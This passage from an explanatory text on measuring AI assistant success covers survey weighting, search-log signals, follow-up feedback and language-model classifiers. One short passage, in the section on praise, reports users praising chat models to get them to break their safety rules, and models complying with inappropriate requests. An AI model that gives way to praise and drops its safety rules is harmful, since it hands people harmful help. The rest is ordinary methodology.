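The weight is 1 divided by the response rate. Each answer about a return stands for 16.7 conversations, because 6% of those users responded, while each answer about a dispute stands for 4.5. The weighted "yes" answers add up to 600 out of 1,000, which recovers the true 60%. The estimate is less precise than one would expect from 140 answers, because 30 people's answers carry half the weight. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate would be between about 53% and 67%.

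This works only if, within each type of request, users with resolved needs are as likely to answer as users with unresolved needs. Suppose the type of request doesn't affect the response rate, and people answer because they are annoyed that the assistant failed. The log doesn't record annoyance, so the developer sees a 14% response rate for every type and gives every answer the same weight of about 7.1. The 60 "yes" answers count as 429, and the estimate stays at 43%. The correct weights would be 10 for a "yes" and 5 for a "no", but to calculate them the developer would need to know how many of the users who didn't answer had their needs met, which the survey was supposed to find out.

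More detailed weights, based on the length of the conversation or whether the user repeated a question, may account for some of the annoyance, but the survey answers can't show how much remains. Without assumptions about the 860 users who didn't answer, the true rate could be from 6%, if none of them had their need met, to 92%, if all of them did.

A smaller survey with a higher response rate can narrow this range considerably. If the developer picks 100 users at random and uses reminders or payment to get 90 of them to answer, the 10 missing answers can change the result for that sample by at most 10 percentage points. Sampling error adds about 10 points either way, but the developer can calculate that error, unlike the bias from users who don't answer.

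## Inferring success from search logs

Most users ignore surveys, but a search engine records what nearly all of them do. Search companies therefore learned to estimate success from what people clicked, how long they stayed on a page, what they typed next and when they stopped. These estimates don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but they are difficult to make because satisfied and unsatisfied people often behave in the same way.

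### Clicks and dwell time

The simplest signal is a click on a search result. A click shows that the title and extract looked promising, but the page may still be useless. People also click the top results more often, even when those results are irrelevant.

Researchers therefore added dwell time, the time a user spends on a result before returning to the search engine. By convention, a click followed by more than 30 seconds without further search activity suggests satisfaction, and a return within 15 seconds suggests dissatisfaction.

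Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, give an example where time spent on a page is misleading. Someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", opened a result and stayed for 36 seconds, long enough to be counted as satisfied. But the page described an accident from 2010. The person then searched for a woman's death in a fatal accident in Greenfield and opened a report from July 2012, which was probably what they had wanted. The opposite error could also occur, since someone who needs a phone number might find it in five seconds and be counted as dissatisfied.

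To test these signals, the researchers took about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine's logs from 2011. At least three judges reviewed each pair, together with the results pages and clicks, and decided whether the first query had satisfied the user. The researchers then checked how well several rules reproduced the judges' decisions:

| Rule for calling a query satisfied | Accuracy | Satisfied queries identified | Unsatisfied queries identified |
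| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user clicked a result | 39% | 64% | 22% |
| The user clicked and stayed at least 30 seconds | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| The next query was not a reformulation | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| A trained classifier using clicks, dwell time and the next query | 84% | 81% | 86% |

These figures imply that the judges considered roughly 60% of the queries unsatisfied, so guessing "unsatisfied" every time would have been more accurate than the 30-second rule. A 50-second threshold raised accuracy only to 61%. The researchers had balanced the sample to include enough of the rarer cases, so it was not typical, but clicks and dwell time clearly predicted satisfaction poorly in it.

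### Reformulation

A reformulation is a follow-up that restates the same need in other words. It suggests that the first results were not good enough. In the test above, it was a far better signal than clicks.

Two features of the test probably made the rule look more accurate than it is. Every query in the sample was followed by another, whereas in a week of ordinary logs a third of queries were not. The judges could also see the next query while they judged the first, so the 79% agreement may partly reflect their use of the same evidence as the rule.

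The rule also counts people as satisfied if they give up and search for something else. This helps explain why it missed about a third of the unsatisfied queries.

Software first has to recognise a reformulation. The simplest method in *Beyond Clicks* counted a second query as a reformulation if it arrived within five minutes of the first and the two shared at least 35% of the longer query's words. This method agreed with the judges 77% of the time. Word overlap can be misleading, because "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words but express different needs. Treating "new york city" as one phrase reduces the overlap. A classifier that combined phrases, individual words, timing and the similarity of the search results agreed with the judges 87% of the time.

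Most of these signals would be misleading for someone checking the heights of several celebrities. They type several "how tall is" queries in quick succession and click nothing, but each answer may be on the results page.

Reformulation also says more about a single query than about the whole search. The researchers examined 7,628 search tasks that 218 people had rated as successful or not when they finished:

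| Queries in the task | Tasks the user rated successful |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 71% |

More queries meant a lower chance of success, but most people who needed five queries still succeeded. In successful tasks, the last query was less similar to the one before, often because the user had picked up a new term from a page they had just read. In failed tasks, people tended to keep rearranging the same words.

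Bing's queries per user once rose because a bug had made its search results worse. A developer who sees more queries should therefore check what they contain before treating the increase as a sign of engagement or failure.

### Time to success

Time to success is the time or number of steps a user takes to meet their information need. A yes-or-no measure leaves this out, even though ten minutes of searching for an answer is worse than ten seconds.

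It is hard to tell from a search log when a user succeeded. If the developer treats the last click or the end of the session as the moment of success, someone who gives up quickly looks like someone who succeeded quickly. Longer gaps between queries can also be a good sign. In *Beyond Clicks*, people averaged 91 seconds between queries in successful tasks and 73 seconds in failed ones, perhaps because they spent more time reading useful results in the successful tasks.

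Averaging time over successes alone can also make a better assistant look slower. Suppose assistant A resolves 60 of 100 needs, each in one minute. Assistant B resolves the same 60 in one minute each and another 30, harder ones, in six minutes each. B's average is 2 minutes 40 seconds, compared with one minute for A, although B does at least as well on every need. The share of all needs resolved within ten minutes, 60% for A and 90% for B, is a fairer comparison.

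### Good and bad abandonment

Search companies long treated abandonment, or leaving without taking further action, as a failure. This made sense when a results page was only a list of links. Then search engines began to show weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers directly on the results page. Castillo, Gionis and colleagues pointed out in *When no clicks are good news* (2010) that a search engine that satisfies people with what it displays will receive fewer clicks.

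Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, tried to estimate how often users abandoned a query after the results page had met their need, which they called good abandonment. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They sampled abandoned Google queries from one week in autumn 2008. For the United States and Japan, they took 400 from phones and 400 from computers in each country, and for China they took 1,000 from phones and 1,000 from computers.

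The logs did not show what people wanted, so the researchers judged it themselves. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind each query without a click. A currency conversion would qualify, but a search for free ringtones would not, because the user wants to download one.

| Abandoned queries that a results page might have satisfied | Phone | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
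| United States | 55% | 32% |
| China | 50% | 23% |
| Japan | 32% | 19% |

They then looked at the pages that Google returned. On average, these clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the qualifying phone queries and 56% of the computer ones. That is very roughly a third of all abandoned phone queries and a seventh of those from computers. Counting every abandoned query as a failure would therefore have been wrong fairly often, especially on phones, though counting them all as successes would have been wrong more often.

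Li and colleagues intended the figures in the table as upper limits, but a judge can also miss a success. While watching a basketball game, one of the researchers searched for "iupui" on his phone to find out the name of the university that was playing. He found the name on the results page and put his phone away. The researchers would have classified that query as an attempt to reach the university's website, which requires a click.

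Later researchers tried to separate good from bad abandonment automatically. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016), Khabsa, Crook and colleagues still called this a hard problem and noted that earlier studies had tackled it only offline, using manually labelled data.

### Modelling the sequence of actions

Each of these signals covers only one part of a search. Hassan, Jones and Klinkner (2010), in *Beyond DCG*, instead modelled the whole sequence of actions, using only what the user did and ignoring the relevance of the results. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is a standard score for how relevant the results of a single query are.

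The method needs a set of past searches that someone has labelled as successful or failed. It then works as follows:

1. Write each search as a sequence of actions, such as a query, a click on a result and the end of the search.
2. In the successful searches, count how often each action follows each other action. If 700 of 1,000 queries led straight to a click on a result, the transition probability from query to click is 0.7.
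3. Do the same for the failed searches, which gives a second set of probabilities.
4. For a new search, multiply the probabilities of its transitions, once with each set. The products are the likelihoods of that sequence among successful and among failed searches.
5. Choose the label with the higher likelihood.

This is a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of each action depends only on the action before it.

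Suppose the traveller with the cancelled flight had used a search engine. They search for "cancelled flight refund", open the airline's page, search again for "refund agency booking" and leave. That is three actions followed by the end of the search. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Transition | Successful searches | Failed searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query to click | 0.7 | 0.4 |
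| Click to query | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Query to end | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood (product) | 0.014 | 0.040 |

The sequence is nearly three times as likely among failed searches as among successful ones, so the model labels this search a failure. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the products for long searches become too small to handle reliably.

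The comparison so far leaves out how common success is. Hassan (2012), in *A Semi-Supervised Approach to Modeling Web Search Satisfaction*, added this by weighting each likelihood by the share of searches with that label. If 80% of searches succeed, the calculation becomes:

P(success | sequence) = (0.8 × 0.014) / (0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 0.040) ≈ 0.58

The same search now narrowly counts as a success. This may well be the better guess for a single search, but a developer looking for failures to investigate might prefer the first version, which flags more of them.

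Some transitions never occur in the training data, and a single zero probability would make the whole product zero, so Hassan added one to every count. With three possible next actions and 100 observations, an unseen transition gets a probability of 1/103 instead of 0. He included dwell time by splitting clicks into short, medium and long ones and treating each as a different action.

He also reduced the need for labels. He trained a first model on a small labelled set and used it to estimate the probability that each unlabelled search had succeeded. He then retrained the model on both sets, weighting the unlabelled searches by those estimates, and repeated the process until the model stopped improving. This helped most when labels were scarce, as they usually are for a developer, who may have millions of logged conversations but only a few hundred survey answers.

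### How accurate the sequence model was

Hassan and colleagues reported 82% accuracy for the 2010 model, which outperformed predictions based on the relevance of the results. However, human judges had labelled more than 70% of those searches successful, so always predicting success would have scored above 70%. The judges also had to guess what each user had wanted.

Hassan used searchers' own ratings for the 2012 study. Volunteers installed a browser toolbar and marked each search as a success or a failure when they finished, which produced more than 10,000 labelled searches. These labels measure whether searchers felt their need had been met, and about 80% were positive.

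A harder test used data from a game in which players searched the web for answers to set questions, so the researchers could check whether each answer was correct. The 2010 model predicted correctness with 68% accuracy and Hassan's version with 67%. Players were right 65% of the time, so always guessing "correct" would have done almost as well. Unlike that guess, the models identified some of the wrong answers, but players' behaviour was a weak guide to whether an answer was true. This is unsurprising because people who believe a wrong answer act as if it were right.

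The model also depends on the design of the search engine it was trained on. In the 2010 data, the odds that a user would stop straight after a query were a tenth as high in successful searches as in failed ones. If the search engine later added direct answers, many more successful searches would end this way, and a model with the old probabilities would count them as failures. The developer would need new labels to compare the new version with the old one.

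### Voice assistants

Voice assistants on phones removed much of the click evidence that search engines had relied on. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, found 0.30 clicks per results page in two weeks of logs from one commercial assistant in July 2015, compared with 0.67 in ordinary mobile search. People could ask for "the third one" instead of tapping it, or listen to the answer.

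Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, adapted the sequence model to intelligent assistants. They asked 60 student interns to complete 10 tasks each with Microsoft's Cortana and to rate their satisfaction after every task. For device commands and simple requests such as directions or the weather, they recorded the user's actions (such as giving a command, saying yes or no, answering a question or selecting an option) and Cortana's (such as carrying out the command, asking for confirmation, offering options, falling back on a web search or reporting an error). In the model, each action's probability depended on the two actions before it.

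Cortana was 3.8 times as likely to carry out the first command immediately in satisfied sessions as in unsatisfied ones. If the user spoke again after Cortana had acted, the session had usually gone wrong, because the user was correcting the result or trying again. Such sequences alone predicted satisfaction on these tasks with 82% accuracy. Adding other signals, such as repeated requests and the speech recogniser's confidence, raised this to 89%.

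In web search tasks, only unsatisfied users switched from speaking to typing, and they seldom did. People also tended to slow down when Cortana had misheard them. Clicks were of little use even in web search, where they gave 65% accuracy, while features of the requests, such as their number, length and timing, gave 81%.

What went with satisfaction depended on the task:

| | Commands and simple requests | Web search | Chat |
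| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average requests per session | 2.4 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Correlation of satisfaction with rated speech recognition | 0.54 | 0.37 | Not significant |
| Correlation of satisfaction with rated understanding of intent | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of satisfaction with reported goal success | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Mishearing mattered most for commands, presumably because a wrong name means a call to the wrong person. The number of requests also meant different things in different tasks. For commands, satisfied sessions averaged 1.7 requests and unsatisfied ones 4.1. In the chat task, participants had to keep a conversation going for about two minutes, so nine requests was normal, and a threshold tuned on commands would have labelled most chats as failures.

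The last row shows that satisfaction and success are related but not interchangeable, since a correlation of 0.7 means that reported success accounts for about half of the variation in satisfaction. Jiang and colleagues chose to predict satisfaction because it tracked whether people became more or less interested in using Cortana over the session. That makes sense for a product team, but success is the better target for a team that wants to measure resolution.

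Kiseleva and colleagues studied longer tasks, such as choosing a holiday destination, checking the weather there, finding a hotel and getting directions to it. They describe a user who gets six useful responses in a row before the assistant mishears a request and loses track of the conversation. The user has to start again and ends up dissatisfied, which an average of the scores for individual responses would not show.

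The 60 student participants were satisfied with 64% of the tasks. A model that used only queries and clicks reached 71% accuracy, largely by labeling most tasks satisfactory, and it identified only 30% of the unsatisfactory ones. The researchers then added signals from the touchscreen, including an estimate of how long the user looked at each answer. If an answer filled a third of the screen for three seconds, two-thirds for six seconds and a fifth for two seconds, the estimate was 1 + 4 + 0.4 = 5.4 seconds. With all the signals, accuracy rose to 81%.

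Both studies took place in quiet rooms, and the researchers chose the tasks. People who are driving, or who can do the task by hand, would probably give up sooner and leave shorter records.

### When the assistant writes the answer

A chat assistant departs further from link-based search than Cortana or a search engine with direct answers, since its reply is usually all it provides. The accuracy figures above do not carry over to chat assistants, but the reasons for the errors give a fair idea of which signals are still useful.

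Clicks are much less informative in conversations with an AI assistant than in web search. Users who open a cited page may be following up a good answer or checking one they doubt, and most users with a satisfactory answer have no need to open anything. Dwell time is only slightly more useful. A 400-word reply takes well over a minute to read, so the 30-second threshold no longer distinguishes satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, and a ten-minute gap could mean that the user is trying out the advice or has stepped away. Estimates of reading time that account for the length of the answer seem more promising, although they would still measure attention rather than success.

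Users normally end a conversation with an assistant by abandoning it, whether or not the advice was right. Li and colleagues could rule out success for abandoned queries that no results page could satisfy, such as a search for ringtones. An assistant can explain, draft and calculate, so far fewer requests can be ruled out this way.

Of the signals used in search logs, reformulation probably carries over best to chat, because people rarely restate a request that the assistant has already met. But it is harder to detect there. The assistant can use earlier messages as context, so a dissatisfied traveller can write "no, I meant the agency", which shares almost no words with the original question. A satisfied traveller might ask for a shorter version of the letter, which is a new request about the same subject. Word overlap and a five-minute limit would misclassify both messages, so developers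 have to classify follow-up messages by meaning.

Time to success remains useful when the log records that the assistant completed an action, such as making a booking or running code that passes a test. The user's next action also matters, as with Cortana, because a booking that the user cancels a minute later was probably a mistake.

When an AI agent searches the web for a user, as in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, the search engine's log records the agent's behavior rather than the user's. The agent may rephrase a query because the results were poor or because it is covering a topic from several angles, and it may stop because it has reached its search limit. These actions don't show whether the user got what they needed, so the developer has to look at the user's messages to the assistant to find out.

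## Interpreting follow-up messages in chat logs

In a chat, the user's next message is often the best evidence in the log of how the last reply went down. But the same words can mean quite different things. Suppose someone asks for weekend trains from Leeds to York, the assistant lists Saturday's, and the user writes "What about Sunday?" There are at least four possible explanations:

- The reply failed, because the user wanted the whole weekend and got half of it.
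- The user is making progress. They have ruled out Saturday and are moving on.
- They are curious whether Sunday would have been cheaper, though they have already settled on a Saturday train.
- They have a new need, because they now want a train home.

The word "weekend" in the first request makes failure more likely, but it doesn't rule out the others.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions to a reply into one positive and four negative types, and counts only reactions that are explicit in the text. One author labelled 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found 101 such reactions in 77 of the conversations. The examples below are invented and continue the request for weekend trains.

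| Type | Example | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Which trains go from Leeds to York on Saturday and Sunday?" | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "That's only Saturday. I need Sunday too." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's not right." | 13 |
| Asks for something the reply should have included | "Are any of these direct?" | 24 |
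| Positive | "Great, thanks." | 9 |

The first type is the chat equivalent of a search reformulation. The fourth is the hardest to apply because the annotator has to guess what the user expected from the reply. In one real conversation, a user said they wanted to know how the model worked, then asked whether they could make it on their own computer. The researchers' software labelled this a request for missing information, while the human annotator had treated it as a new request. The researchers concede that the case is debatable.

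An earlier scheme included a further type, in which the user ignores an error and carries on, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it. An annotator can recognise this type only by knowing that the reply was wrong. The traveller with the cancelled flight carried on in this way when they asked for help wording a letter to the wrong company.

### Labelling every message

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same types but labelled every user message after the first. They chose 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and later dropped one from LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats.

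Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 85% of messages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1. The researchers' kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for which of all the types it was. So people can agree fairly well on whether a user is reacting to a reply, and somewhat less well on the type of feedback.

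| Position of the user's message | Contained feedback, LMSYS | Contained feedback, WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Almost all of this feedback was negative, but that doesn't mean nearly every reply failed. People who got what they wanted from the first reply had often left by the fifth message, so the later rows mostly contain conversations that needed more work. Many of the WildChat messages also came from a few long conversations.

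Other researchers have found much less feedback in WildChat:

- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the messages. Leaving out first messages, about 45% were praise or further attempts at the same request, and the rest were new requests.
- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had another model classify 10,000 follow-ups. It labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.

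For the 34 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, the equivalent figure is 92%. The studies used different samples and also defined feedback differently, so a figure for how often users give feedback means little without the labelling rules. Peng and colleagues counted only explicit feedback at this stage, and Jin, Xu and colleagues counted substantial reformulations as new requests.

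The studies disagree about whether some follow-up messages show satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues give "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction. When Peng and colleagues built their training data, they counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval because the user was still engaged. Both are reasonable guesses, but each will be wrong for some users.

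### How well language models find feedback

Labelling by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When they showed it short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it recognised the feedback 81% of the time. When it labelled every message in a whole conversation, its accuracy fell to 42%. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback.

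Labelling every message as feedback would have been right about 83% of the time, because feedback was so common in these conversations. The model scored higher with three labels (55%) and with the full set (49%) than with two. Merging one set of answers into broader labels can't lower the score, so the figures presumably come from separate runs or different ways of counting.

Newer models seem better at recognizing feedback. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and checked 200 of its labels by hand. Most of its positive and negative labels were correct. But they don't report how much feedback it missed in whole conversations, which was GPT-4o-mini's main weakness.

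### Praise for the wrong reasons

Praise is an imperfect sign of success. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones in each collection, and found that the requests that led to praise tended to be slightly more toxic. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were using praise to encourage the model to break its safety rules, a practice known as "jailbreaking".

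When a user praises the assistant for helping with a harmful request, the praise may be accurate, since the user got what they came for. The conversation would count as resolved, but no developer should want more like it. It makes sense to record harmful requests separately instead of relabelling them as failures.

Complaints can mislead in the same way. Peng and colleagues found users objecting when a model had rightly refused a sensitive request, and corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints in a set of 186,000. A reward model trained on the uncorrected data preferred the proper refusal in 29% of test cases, compared with 90% for one trained on the corrected data.

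### Changed and added conditions

A user can also change the conditions of a request. In *Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues studied this using Cue:, a conversational search service from the Korean company Naver. They had 72 people carry out set tasks, such as choosing a dishwasher for about $500. They derived 18 patterns from 250 of the resulting exchanges, each made up of a query, a reply and the next query. Seven patterns describe why the user continued, and 11 describe what the follow-up did.

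They then prompted GPT-4 to assign the patterns. On 247 other exchanges from the lab, it matched human labels 74% of the time for the user's motive and 71% for the action, or about 73% overall. They also ran it on 2,061 exchanges from the live service in early 2024. Eight trained evaluators had already rated how well the first reply in each of these exchanges met the user's intent.

Ratings were lower when the user went on to clarify the original query, exclude a condition ("not that brand"), substitute one ("in Busan instead") or criticise the reply. They were not notably lower when the user narrowed a request, for example by adding a price limit to a search for gifts.

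There are several reasons to be cautious about this link. The ratings came from evaluators, who had to infer what the user wanted. The researchers also left out 239 exchanges in which the evaluators couldn't tell the intent or judged that the reply had failed completely, so the worst failures are missing. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one example given to GPT-4, a homeowner asks how to apply for a rental loan and then asks about the income requirements. The second message is labeled as clarifying the original query, but it could just as well be the next question.

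A follow-up message may also state a condition that the assistant had no way of knowing. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 48% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 classifications they checked.

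The first recipe was therefore a reasonable answer to the request as written, but a vegan can't use it. Whether the need was met should be labeled separately from whether the assistant made a mistake. Reward models have the same problem, since their scores in Liu and colleagues' tests depended heavily on whether their input included the follow-up.

### Failures of mutual understanding

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at follow-ups as part of "grounding", the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. They separated messages that build on a reply, such as "Can you make it longer?", from those that deal with a misunderstanding. The second group has three members:

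- In a repair, the user corrects the assistant directly, for example by saying they meant a different programming language.
- In a reformulation, the user puts the same request in other words.
- In a restart, the user opens a new conversation and, within 30 minutes, repeats or repairs an earlier request.

Across WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, 18% of user messages were repairs and 5% were reformulations. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. The tasks were different, so the quality of the assistant explains only part of that gap. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels after the researchers checked it on a small sample. The human annotators often disagreed, before discussing their differences, about whether a user was seeking clarification or just asking for more information.

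Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the previous message had also addressed one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. One bad reply may well lead to another, but differences in how hard requests are would produce the same pattern too. Either way, a second correction in a row is a good reason to have someone read the conversation.

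Restarts are easy to miss because each new conversation looks like a fresh request. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of conversations were restarts.

The assistants rarely tried to prevent these problems. They asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while users did so in 6% of theirs.

### What silence and complaints leave out

Users often don't complain about a chatbot's errors. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, examined Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that Amazon Alexa customers could talk to for fun. In 100 randomly chosen exchanges, the bot made 53 errors, and users immediately expressed dissatisfaction after only eight of them (15%). Some users patiently explained what the bot had got wrong.

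See and Manning also made an early attempt to predict dissatisfaction. They trained a model on about 315,000 exchanges to estimate, from the conversation so far and the bot's next reply, whether the user would react badly. Its predictions correlated with the labels at 0.30. They were related to whether the user had already been dissatisfied, but almost unrelated to whether the bot had just made an error. Even so, when the model chose among 20 possible replies, a human evaluator preferred its choice to a random alternative in 46% of cases, preferred the alternative in 36%, and had no preference in the rest.

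Chirpy Cardinal was a social chatbot built on a now very old model, and its users had no particular problem to solve. People with a real task have more reason to object to a bad reply, but many still don't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked 107 people to mark the replies in their own ChatGPT conversations that had dissatisfied them, and they marked 511. They had often done nothing about the problem, and 72% of the problems they did try to fix remained unsolved.

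These reports allow a much stricter test of follow-ups, because the labels come from the users themselves. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used the 824 user messages in the English part of the data. Of these, 17.8% came straight after a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. The paper tested whether models could pick out those messages, and scored them on precision (the share of flagged messages that were correctly flagged), averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score about 18% and perfect detection 100%.

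The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1, which was not trained on the data, reached 26%. A small trained model scored 32% from the assistant's reply alone, so seeing the user's follow-up added very little for that model, though it helped GPT-5.1 somewhat. The dataset is small, and more data would probably help the trained models, but for now it is unwise to treat any classifier's label for a follow-up as the user's opinion.

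Follow-up messages can be a misleading sign of whether a reply satisfied the user. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick and then wrote "5 more", which looks like enthusiasm, but they had marked the list as dissatisfying. In Japanese data that Saito and colleagues collected, a user told the assistant that it had the wrong television broadcast, yet had not marked the reply as dissatisfying. GPT-5.1 could also misclassify an ordinary change of topic as a complaint. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods in English but not in Polish or Japanese, although those samples were tiny.

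*TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users of AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, with the same weight as a thumbs-down. This would count good abandonment, where users leave because they have what they need, as failure.

### A procedure for reading follow-ups

Follow-ups are still useful if the developer doesn't ask too much of them. A workable procedure has four steps:

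1. **Separate new needs from old ones.** For each message, decide whether it continues an earlier need or starts another. Do the same for the user's later conversations, so that restarts are linked to the first attempt.
2. **Label what the message does.** It might add a detail, correct an error, repeat the request, ask for something missing, move to the next step or express thanks. Allow more than one label, since a user can praise a reply and ask for a correction in the same message. Have two people label a sample and report their agreement.
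3. **Treat silence as unknown.** If the user leaves without comment, don't count it as success or failure.
4. **Check a sample against users' reports.** Ask people whose conversations contain signs of trouble, and also people whose conversations don't.

The second group in step 4 matters because it is usually much larger. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations contain a correction or a repeated request. The developer asks the users in 100 of those conversations, and in 100 of the other 800, whether their need was met. If 60 in the first group and 20 in the second say no, the estimate is 120 + 160 = 280 unmet needs, more than half of them in conversations with no correction or repeated request. This estimate assumes that everyone answers, so the earlier warnings about survey response apply.

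For the traveller's conversation, the labels would be:

| What the traveller did | Same need? | Function | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned the online agency | Yes | Adds a detail | The advice about the airline's form may no longer apply |
| Asked for help wording the request | Yes | Moves to the next step | Progress, or an error the traveller hasn't noticed |
| Wrote "thanks" | Yes | Expresses thanks | The traveller was probably satisfied at that point |
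| Left | Unknown | None | Unknown |

The user doesn't correct the assistant or repeat a request here, so this conversation would fall among the 800 that looked fine. The first label, for messages that add a detail, is the most useful because a reviewer can check whether the next reply took the detail into account. In this case, the assistant wrote to the airline despite the added detail.

If the traveller opens a new conversation five weeks later because the airline has sent them to the agency, step 1 links it to the same refund, and the first conversation is reclassified as a failure. The 30-minute limit that Shaikh and colleagues used for restarts would exclude the new conversation. If the traveller phones the agency instead, only a later survey could reveal the failure.

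## Labelling whole conversations with a language model

People can read and label a few hundred conversations, but a popular assistant has many millions. AI companies therefore give transcripts to a language model, which labels each conversation as successful or not. Such a conversation classifier covers users who don't answer surveys, and it can use the whole exchange instead of one follow-up message. The success rate it produces depends on the question in the prompt and on how often the model mislabels a conversation.

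### Learning a rubric from rated conversations

The simplest classifier is a single prompt that asks whether the user was satisfied. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, instead had GPT-4 work out the criteria from conversations that users had already rated. They called the method SPUR, for Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics. It has three steps:

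1. **Extract reasons.** The researchers show GPT-4 a conversation and say whether the user clicked "like" or "dislike". GPT-4 lists up to three ways in which the user's messages expressed that opinion, or answers "none".
2. **Condense the reasons into a rubric.** GPT-4 reads the reasons for satisfaction in batches of 100 and writes a list of ten common signs. It receives that list again with the next batch and revises it. A separate run produces ten signs of dissatisfaction.
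3. **Score new conversations.** GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present. If it is, GPT-4 gives it 1 to 10 points for its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction. The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

For Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the signs of satisfaction included thanking the assistant, accepting its suggestions and showing no frustration. Repeating a request and changing the topic abruptly were signs of dissatisfaction.

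The traveller with the cancelled flight showed all three of those signs of satisfaction. If the signs earned 6, 6 and 5 points and there were no signs of dissatisfaction, the conversation would score 17, which suggests a satisfied user. The traveller probably did feel satisfied. But GPT-4 is instructed to consider the assistant's replies only as context for the user's messages, so the wrong address on the letter would not lower the score. SPUR estimates how satisfied the user felt, so a developer who wants to know whether the advice was correct needs a different prompt.

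Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on Bing Copilot, using 400 rated conversations for training, and on three public datasets from more specialised systems. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision with recall (the share of real cases that a method finds).

| Method | Bing Copilot | Average of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPUR | 75 | 66 |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 68 | 61 |
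| GPT-4 with two rated examples | 62 | 53 |
| Linear regression on a numerical summary of the text | 73 | 34 |
| A reward model | 53 | 49 |

The reward model's score of 53 looks like a mistake, because the precision and recall reported with it allow at most 48. At either score, the reward model predicted users' ratings poorly. SPUR had the best F1 on every dataset, but its lead over a single prompt ranged from less than one point to nine. These results are for a 2024 model, and the gap may well be different now.

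The method of learning criteria from examples has lasted better than the scores. The Copilot rubric worked less well on other datasets, and learning a new rubric for each one raised F1 by 9% to 21%. For a hotel and restaurant booking system, for instance, GPT-4 added false confirmations to the signs of dissatisfaction.

A rubric also reflects the biases in the ratings used to build it. In one week of Copilot data, users gave relatively more praise through the thumbs buttons and more complaints in their messages. People who complain only in writing would be missing from the training data.

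### What three companies measure

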